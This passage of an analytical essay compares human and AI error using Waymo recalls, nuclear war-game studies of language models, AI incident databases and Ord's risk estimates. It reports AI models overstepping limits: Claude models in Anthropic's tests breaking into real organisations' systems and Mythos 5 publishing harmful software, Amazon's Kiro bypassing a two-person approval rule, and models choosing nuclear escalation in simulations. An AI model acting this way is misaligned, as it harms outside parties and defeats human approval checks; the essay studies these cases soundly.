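Cerf and Waytz's point that machines are easier to fix than people also answers part of the worry about shared failures, because developers can correct a shared fault in every machine at once. Teaching one learner driver to obey a police officer's hand signals does not improve the others. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished its update for police directions on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. When the company had no fix for closed lanes, it could still take every car off the freeway. No government could do that with all the human drivers who misread construction signs. A shared fault is also easier to discover, because each incident is evidence about the whole fleet.

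Over a long period, this advantage may be the most important difference between human and machine error. People have known for decades that drink-driving is dangerous, and many still do it.

But the advantage depends on the correction working. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had passed stopped school buses. US regulators are now investigating whether the update failed, since most of the violations they are examining happened after Waymo installed it. The construction-zone problem also came back after a recall and software changes. Each correction also updates every car, so it can introduce the same new fault into all of them.

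The correction also has to arrive in time. Developers can learn from a fault that causes a minor incident every few days and remove it before it does much damage. When a fault does most of its harm within hours, even a quick update protects only the machines that have not failed yet. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but this did not help most of the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

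## People and language models in simulated nuclear crises

War games are the nearest substitute for testing people and AI in a real nuclear crisis. Nobody can run controlled trials of such crises, and no AI held Petrov's job, or a president's, during the Cold War's false alarms. In a war game, players take the roles of leaders or advisers in a fictional crisis and choose what to do. Researchers can give people and language models the same briefing and options, then compare their choices.

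Some war games are experiments, but many exist to train their players, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains, and others help analysts explore a new problem. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends games with controlled variables for studying how AI could affect nuclear decisions, partly because war games suit problems with no obvious right answer.

The lack of a right answer also limits what a game can measure. A car crash is a failure whether a person or a computer is driving, but a threat of force might start a war or prevent one. Researchers can count how often people and models escalate, but they have to decide which choices were mistakes before they can calculate an error rate.

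People's choices also depend heavily on the game. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, describes two sets of nuclear games at RAND in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Emery thinks the main reason was that the social scientists' game was much more realistic and engaged the players' emotions. But Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, argues that no simulation can reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. He quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that such pressure brought out unsuspected strengths in some people and overwhelmed others.

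### The evidence behind Cerf and Waytz's claim

Cerf and Waytz write that senior leaders in war games involving weapons of mass destruction showed an "alarming tendency to err on the side of initiating catastrophic attacks". They add that in their own exploration of critical decisions, AI did better than people in nearly all scenarios. They cite only a link to the *Financial Times* for the claim about leaders and nothing for the claim about AI. They don't report how many leaders took part, which AI system they used or how they scored the decisions, so readers can't check either claim.

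The AI reportedly usually made a choice that people rejected at first but came to accept after more careful thought. If so, the people's main fault was haste, and giving leaders more time might help as much as giving them an AI. If the leaders had seen the AI's answer before they changed their minds, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it was right.

In published games, human players don't show a simple tendency to attack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study with 580 players, varied whether teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether their own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not lead teams to strike first. The greater concern was teams that were confident in their own cyber weapons, because they planned more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

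### Experts and models in the same crisis

The most direct comparison of people and AI, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It gave the same simulated crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president on how to respond and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team has to plan what to do next.

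Players could choose from 21 actions over the two moves, including diplomacy, cyber attacks and military strikes. None was nuclear, so the game can't test Cerf and Waytz's claim about catastrophic attacks. The researchers also varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and how aggressively China responded. Only China's response made a significant difference, both for the human teams and for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

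GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions as often as the experts did, to within statistical error. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The oldest model was therefore the closest to the experts by this count, but the count gives every action equal weight, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire on the Chinese vessels. With only 48 human teams, the study could also have missed some real differences.

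In the first move, all three models were clearly more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon, but only for automated targeting.

Some changes to the instructions affected the results. Each model played a whole team and could write out the team's discussion before choosing. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than them. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to open fire, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation. Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change any model's choices.

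That last result is a problem for Cerf's digital twin, which has to reproduce how a particular leader reasons. A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way can't do this. Newer models may do better, but somebody would have to test them against real leaders' decisions.

The researchers told the models to imitate a team of people, so the study measured how well they did so. The actions a model chooses while imitating a general may differ from those it would recommend to a real one.

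### What the 95% counts

In February 2026 many news outlets reported that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, with no human players. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

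On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options but not the scores.

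Payne gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The paper gives 95% both as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both figures can be correct, since 95% is 20 games out of 21 and only one side has to reach 450 for a game to count as nuclear use. But using the same figure for both has caused confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for signalling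 in its headline and for tactical use in a quotation from Payne. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95% of scenarios, and then gives the same figure for signalling.

The category of tactical use is too broad. It covers everything from 450 up, but the options at 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities, so a game could count as nuclear use even if no one fired a nuclear weapon.

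Accidents also raise the numbers. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. An increase of three steps can turn a decision to move tactical weapons forward into firing one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were such accidents. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

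The 95% figure is a share of games, and the share of decisions was much lower. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above that came before a game's last turn. Even if both sides had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or about 11%.

The rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they were told that all options "must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which is less surprising in a game that rewards escalation. People playing to win under these rules might also have used nuclear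 weapons often.

Still, the three models played the same game very differently. GPT-5.2's play changed most with the scenario. It reached 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. The games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. Even so, a tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 much safer than it was.

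### The same model in a different test

GPT-5.2 looks far more restrained in a test from August 2026. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. Seventy-six scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes, and they gave each prompt to every model five times.

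In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Part of the contrast with Payne's results arises because the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, at least one side would use a nuclear weapon in about 47% of games. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the rules, since the benchmark has no opponent to beat and no territory to win.

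Within the benchmark, the answers also varied by country. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4, but had no significant effect on most of the other models.

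The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked such a model for advice once couldn't know whether it would give different advice if asked again. Consistency alone wouldn't make the advice safe, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

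The results therefore depend on the model, the prompt and the rules. People are inconsistent too, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues that the biases and subtle cues that affect supermarket choices may also affect leaders' decisions about nuclear war. But the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so much that a comparison would have needed responses from a wide range of people, which they recommend collecting in future. Until someone does, a 2% rate of nuclear use can't show whether the models are more or less dangerous than people.

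### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that these experiments test something that won't happen. It says no government will let AI launch nuclear weapons, because opponents could manipulate the AI's inputs, there has never been a nuclear war to train it on, and political leaders wouldn't give up the most important decision of their lives. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

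Official commitments support this. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of commitment to human control.

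But the commentator goes too far in writing that Biden and Xi gave up something they would never have considered. *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, Clingendael Spectator, 2021) notes that both superpowers began building automatic nuclear command systems in the 1960s. Russia announced in 2011 that it had reactivated one, called Perimetr, although it insists that a human is always in control. Some American analysts have called for an AI "dead hand" that would detect an attack and direct the response. The officials whom Onderco and Zutt interviewed expected people to keep making launch decisions, so states do seem unlikely to hand those decisions over entirely to machines for now.

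Governments could become more tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions. Analysts who want more automation argue that new missiles leave leaders too little time to respond, and one commentator agrees that the time is getting shorter. In the simulated crises in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, vulnerability to cyber attack also made teams more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. Governments may be least likely to keep promises of human control when they fear they won't have time to.

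The argument is less convincing about advice. The commentator may be right that leaders wouldn't blindly follow an AI against their own judgement, but an AI can influence a leader who hasn't formed a judgement yet. If it selects the satellite images an analyst sees, or drafts the three options that reach the president, the president may never learn about other options. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists.

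The commentator's own evidence supports the same conclusion. Leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear in a crisis, and some of the most dangerous American proposals during the Cuban Missile Crisis came early, before discussion ruled them out. A staff short of time has good reason to ask an AI for those first ideas, and automation bias would make the staff less likely to question the AI's answers.

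### How AI could make people err

The commentator thinks AI raises the risk of nuclear war mainly through people, in three ways.

The first is arms racing. Germany launched 59% as many capital ships as Britain between 1908 and 1912 and could still threaten the Royal Navy, and China deters the United States with far fewer warheads. With AI, by contrast, leaders seem to believe that falling behind would mean losing everything, perhaps permanently, so each side's progress frightens the other. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly what politicians and strategists have written about AI, which doesn't show how much more likely racing makes war. It also isn't clear that this racing is human error, and the same is true of the race between AI companies.

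The second is miscalculation. Leaders can count an enemy's ships, but they can't easily judge how good its military AI or their own is. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in bombers and then in missiles, and similar mistakes about AI would be harder to correct. AI also makes convincing fakes easy to produce. Its own errors can mislead the people who rely on it, in which case the danger comes from both AI failure and human misjudgement.

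The third is shorter decision times. Leaders have traditionally had about 15–30 minutes to confirm an attack and decide how to respond. The commentator argues that AI-enabled hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre around sensors, could reduce this to less than ten minutes. This fits the model by Barrett and colleagues, in which extra time to check an alarm lowered the risk of war. It's less clear how much of the reduction would be due to AI, since Onderco and Zutt treat hypersonic weapons as a separate technology that increases the demand for AI.

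If the commentator is right, limits on fast missiles might do more good than another promise to keep AI out of launch decisions. But all three mechanisms begin with AI and end with a human decision, so they don't show that people are the greater danger.

### Leaders with AI advisers

The experiments compare people and models as if one or the other would be in charge, but the most likely arrangement is a human leader with AI as one of several advisers. The risk would then depend both on how often the leader and the AI make mistakes and on how the leader uses the advice.

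Suppose that, in a false alarm, a leader acting alone would wrongly launch 10% of the time, and an AI would wrongly advise launching 5% of the time. If their errors are independent and a launch requires both to be wrong, a mistaken launch happens in 0.5% of false alarms. If the leader always follows the AI's advice, it happens in 5%. But a leader who is slightly afraid of looking weak might launch 80% of the time when the AI advises launching and 9% of the time when it advises waiting. A mistaken launch would then happen in about 12.6% of false alarms, a higher rate than for either alone.

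These experiments give good reason to distrust a model's nuclear advice, because it can change with the wording, the deadline or a second attempt. They don't show how leaders would use such advice, or whether it would make people's decisions better or worse. Lamparth and colleagues tested experts without AI advisers, and Payne and the benchmark tested only models.

A better experiment would randomly assign experienced officials to face the same false alarm with no AI, a reliable AI or an AI that is sometimes confidently wrong, and compare how often each group launches. European Leadership Network (2026) took a step in this direction with a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis in which participants received uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The simulation was part of a workshop on how human and machine biases interact. Measuring how these biases affect the risk of a launch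 would take many more games, including some without the AI.

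## Causes recorded in lists of AI risks and incidents

Some researchers collect descriptions of AI risks, or reports of harm involving AI, and record what caused each one. They usually report the results as percentages, which can be mistaken for a measure of how much danger comes from people and how much from AI.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a project led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, combines many published lists of AI risks in one database. As *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains, the researchers look for documents that classify AI risks, copy out the categories and subcategories, and code each one by entity, intent and timing.

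The entity is "human" if people's decisions or actions cause the risk, "AI" if an AI system's do, and "other" if the cause is something else or unclear. Intent depends on whether the risk is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and timing depends on whether the risk arises before or after developers deploy the system. For example, if a propagandist uses a language model to write fake news, the risk is human, intentional and post-deployment. A risk coded as human and unintentional is roughly a human error.

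| Version | Risks listed | AI | Human | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2024 | 777 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Updated version, 2025 | 1,612 | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Journal version, 2026 | 1,725 | 42% | 38% | 21% |

In the journal version, *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) had enough information to code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. They also widened the definition of "other" to include risks that arise from people and AI interacting.

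The drop from 51% to 41% reflects the addition of documents that focus more on what people do, not an improvement in AI safety. Between those two versions, the researchers added 22 documents and about 835 risks. If they didn't change the older codes, they attributed roughly 32% of the new risks to AI and 44% to people.

The percentages are shares of the risk descriptions in the source documents. The researchers coded each risk as the original document presented it, "without interpretation", so the same danger can get different codes. "Developers release a model that gives dangerous medical advice" would be a human risk, while "A model gives dangerous medical advice" would be an AI risk. A risk that ten documents mention can appear ten times, and a document that divides privacy into six subcategories adds more entries than one that mentions extinction once.

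Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is. In the 2025 version, exposure to toxic content made up 8% of the risks and AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones made up 7%, but the larger share doesn't mean that toxic content is the greater danger.

The split between people and AI should be treated with the same caution, which Slattery and colleagues don't always apply. They suggest that regulators could address risks caused by people through training requirements and those caused by AI through technical standards, but the best remedy for a human error is often a technical change, such as a plug that fits its socket only one way.

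### Incidents that have already happened

Records of real incidents avoid part of this problem because they list only cases where something went wrong or nearly did. The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. It also includes MIT's codes for entity, intent and timing, which are assigned automatically rather than by people reading each report.

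In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, about 51% of incidents had an intentional cause and 2% arose before deployment. The written summary does not give separate figures for incidents caused by people and by AI. Malicious actors were the largest category, with 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025, while failures and limitations of AI systems made up 22%. Most of the malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These findings fit Huemer's worry about misuse better than Cerf and Waytz's worry about poor judgement.

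In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), human coders found a similar pattern across 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a comparable collection. For each incident, they recorded one or more technical or user failures that contributed most directly to the harm.

About 60% of the incidents (301) involved a failure in how someone used the AI, 118 a failure in its development or evaluation, 112 a failure in its design, and nine a failure in its release. Malicious use was the most common single failure, with 198 incidents, many of them involving deepfakes. Hallucination, in which a system presents false claims as facts, contributed to 56.

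However, "use" covers several things, including 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating, and 23 of improper use, in which somebody relied on AI for professional work without checking the output properly. Improper use is the closest of these to ordinary human error. A writer could therefore cite the same study as evidence that people cause 60% of incidents or that human error causes 5%. Neither figure includes mistakes by developers, which the study records under other headings.

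Some incidents had both a human and a technical cause. When people presented an AI's false information in court, Li and colleagues coded hallucination and improper use as causes, because the harm required both. In such cases, each cause has an attributable fraction of 100%.

The choice of incidents also affects the result. Li and colleagues contrast their findings with Velázquez and colleagues' analysis of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious. They attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes impersonation easy. That is plausible, but news coverage may also contribute to it. Li and colleagues warn that reporters may give too much attention to deepfakes and too little to faults that companies find in their own tests.

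Some of the recorded harm may not have happened. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the coders assumed the decision was wrong.

### Where people and agents go wrong together

A more recent study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), puts less weight on assigning blame. It examined 695 incidents from the same two databases and sorted them into 12 types of failure according to where the interaction between a person and an AI agent broke down. One incident could involve several types.

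The most common problem was a boundary violation, with 261 incidents, in which the agent did more than the user thought they had asked for. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected other actions or people.

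This approach can be more useful than arguing about blame. In December 2025 Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. The change took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues record that authority granted for one purpose extended to another. That points to a specific repair, whereas blame could fall on either the agent's decision or the people who let it inherit those rights.

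Wang and colleagues mainly conclude that the form of a failure depends heavily on how much the agent does before a person is next involved, which people decide when they deploy it. All 12 types occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent worked more independently. But the agent was working more independently in 54 of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem too late to stop it. They note that most incidents with independent agents are recent, so they can't fully separate the effect of autonomy from that of other changes in AI products.

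The study also shows that a count can easily miss incidents already on record. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 entries that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the two databases would contain nearly 230 more.

### Who answers for an incident

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found little sign that the people who cause an incident answer for it when their identity is known. In almost 45% of the incidents, the same company or person had both developed and deployed the AI, but these made up only 33% of the incidents with a recorded response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response.

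Most of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents and legislators rather than from anyone responsible. For example, after fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and people called for new laws. The database's editors set out to record official responses from developers and deployers, but only five of the 163 reports they tagged as responses were of that kind.

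When journalists or regulators pressed a company for comment, it often blamed somebody else. A hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, and a spokesperson said that customers could adjust it themselves. That response shifts blame towards the user, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

The victim's identity may also affect how a company responds. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages, the company responded with a blog post. After a later incident that harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month. Richards, Benn and Zilka call this evidence tentative, and only 48 incidents had any recorded response. Their findings are still a good reason not to infer who caused the harm from a record of who apologised.

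### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are useful for comparing these methods because the company published two accounts within six weeks and changed its view of the cause.

Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computer systems before releasing them, so that it can design suitable safeguards. In these tests, the model had to find secret information in a fictional scenario built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model did have internet access, and neither company noticed. In seven test runs, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

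On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which would make human error the main cause. The models had false information about their situation, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but now identified the models' misaligned behaviour as a second failure. The models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could do harm.

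Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic re-ran the test from earlier points, the model usually continued its attack.

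Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

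This is good evidence that the false instructions don't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. It isn't evidence of the power-seeking that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The models pursued their assigned aim, but by means their developers did not want.

AI models can also take unauthorised actions without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The model had deliberately been given internet access.

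People also contributed to the misalignment. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task. Anthropic released the other version, largely because employees found it much more usable. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably helped make the model unusually misaligned. The case therefore involves human error in both the test environment and the training.

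News organisations mostly emphasised the configuration. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* attributes the incidents to a mistake that gave the models internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures, since one partner had built all the tests. The shared partner helps explain why all four models could reach real systems, but not why they responded so differently once they did.

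Both detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate, with access to Anthropic's staff and a wide range of transcripts.

The studies would probably code the case like this:

| Coding rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Human and unintentional if the description is about the misconfiguration, AI if it is about the models' behaviour, "other" if it is about both; pre-deployment |
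| Li and colleagues | A failure of development or evaluation, perhaps of common-sense reasoning; no specific code for a misconfigured test |
| Wang and colleagues | A boundary violation and an undetected failure by a highly autonomous agent, if a test counts as deployment |
| Richards, Benn and Zilka | Known developer, harm to organisations, official response |

Under MIT's rule, a coder who read only the July account would probably choose "human", while one who read the September account might choose "other", although both describe the same events. Intent is just as hard to code. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognised as real, so one could call the harm intentional. For Mythos 5, the answer depends on whether it really believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about this based only on what the model wrote.

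### The Binance theft

A case with clear human malice is easier to classify by cause, but the classification leaves out much of what happened. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A November 2026 Futurism report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

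MIT's rule would classify the cause of the Binance hack as human, intentional and post-deployment. But the hijacked AI tool was Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. AI failure contributed alongside malice if the tool should have resisted the hijacking, and human error also contributed if the sham interviews deceived any of Binance's staff.

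Better judgement by either the testers or the models could have prevented the break-ins in the Anthropic tests, where nobody wanted to harm an outside organisation. The attackers at Binance did want to do harm, and better-aligned AI might not have stopped them if the tool simply did what its apparent user asked.

### What the lists leave out

A list of incidents counts every entry equally. The Binance theft would count once, as the unwanted eggs do, although it cost about 200 million times as much. Adding up financial losses would help with theft, but researchers would still have to decide how to compare money with deaths or humiliation.

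The lists also don't record how much AI systems are used, so readers can't calculate error rates from them. The share of malicious incidents in the tracker rose to 57% for 2025, which might reflect more malice, more use of deepfake tools, more interest from journalists, or fewer reports of other problems.

Even when someone counts the occasions for failure, it can be hard to choose the right ones. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of how often a model breaks in when it can reach real systems and can't finish its task honestly, because most of the runs probably didn't put a model in that position. In a simulation designed to create that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying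 these results to the real world.

Most incidents also have to appear in the news before anyone adds them to a database. Richards, Benn and Zilka note that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on reports in English and that a few prolific contributors submit many of them. The break-ins at Anthropic might never have become public if the company hadn't searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations it initially managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

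These databases leave out human errors that involve no AI, which is their most important omission for comparing people with AI. They don't record a surgeon operating on the wrong knee or an engineer misreading a pressure gauge, however much harm results. Using them to decide whether people or AI cause more harm would be like comparing human drivers with Waymo's cars using only crashes that involved a Waymo.

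## Expert estimates of catastrophe, hazard by hazard

No list of incidents contains an existential catastrophe, so anyone estimating that risk has to rely partly on experts' judgement. Experts nearly always estimate it hazard by hazard, giving a probability for AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, but seldom for human error.

One reason experts estimate risk by hazard rather than by human error is that a forecast needs an outcome people could recognise afterwards. If nuclear weapons killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would know it, but they might never agree on whether the war began with a mistake. Experts also tend to specialise in one hazard. Virologists study pathogens and missile officers know launch procedures, but hardly anyone knows how often people make serious mistakes in both fields. Some hazards are also much easier to measure than error. Astronomers have worked out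 the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) puts the chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war is a rare attempt to measure the risk from error, and it covers only one kind of mistake with one kind of weapon.

### Ord's table

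The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years.

| Hazard | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
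| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The largest estimate is Ord's 10% for AI. According to Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction*, Ord believed the typical AI expert saw about a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century. He believed people working on alignment thought that, if such AI arrived, humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving and keeping control of its future. Multiplying the 50% chance of arrival by the remaining 20% chance of failure gives 10%. Someone who accepted the 20% but thought such AI was almost certain to arrive would put the risk at nearly 20%.

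Ord warned that his estimates give only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The AI estimate could therefore be as low as 3% or as high as 30%. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even this surprisingly precise, and suspected that some of the estimates could be wrong by much more. *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes the figures for AI and engineered pandemics, the two largest named risks. It explains that if these risks were small, Ord's claim that humanity is in a short period of uniquely high risk would be hard to maintain.

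In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change without updating them, because none had changed much relative to his rounding. He said climate risk had fallen, partly because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely. He said nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia due to expire and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

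He saw no clear trend in the risk from pandemics or AI. Companies were racing to build AI, but governments had started to take the danger seriously. He thought the shift from game-playing systems to language models had mixed effects, and was reassured that language models weren't inherently agents. Developers have since turned them into agents that act on their own for long periods, including those in the Anthropic and Amazon incidents, so this is less reassuring than it was in 2024.

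### Sorting the same numbers by cause

If unaligned AI counts as a machine risk and everything else that people cause counts as a human risk, the estimates are 10% for machine risk and about 9% for human risk (3.3 + 3.3 + 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1). Each number could be wrong by a factor of three, so the difference of one percentage point is not meaningful.

Someone else might say that building an unaligned AI would be a human mistake. With the same estimates, people would then account for nearly all the risk in the table, and natural hazards for about a thousandth of it.

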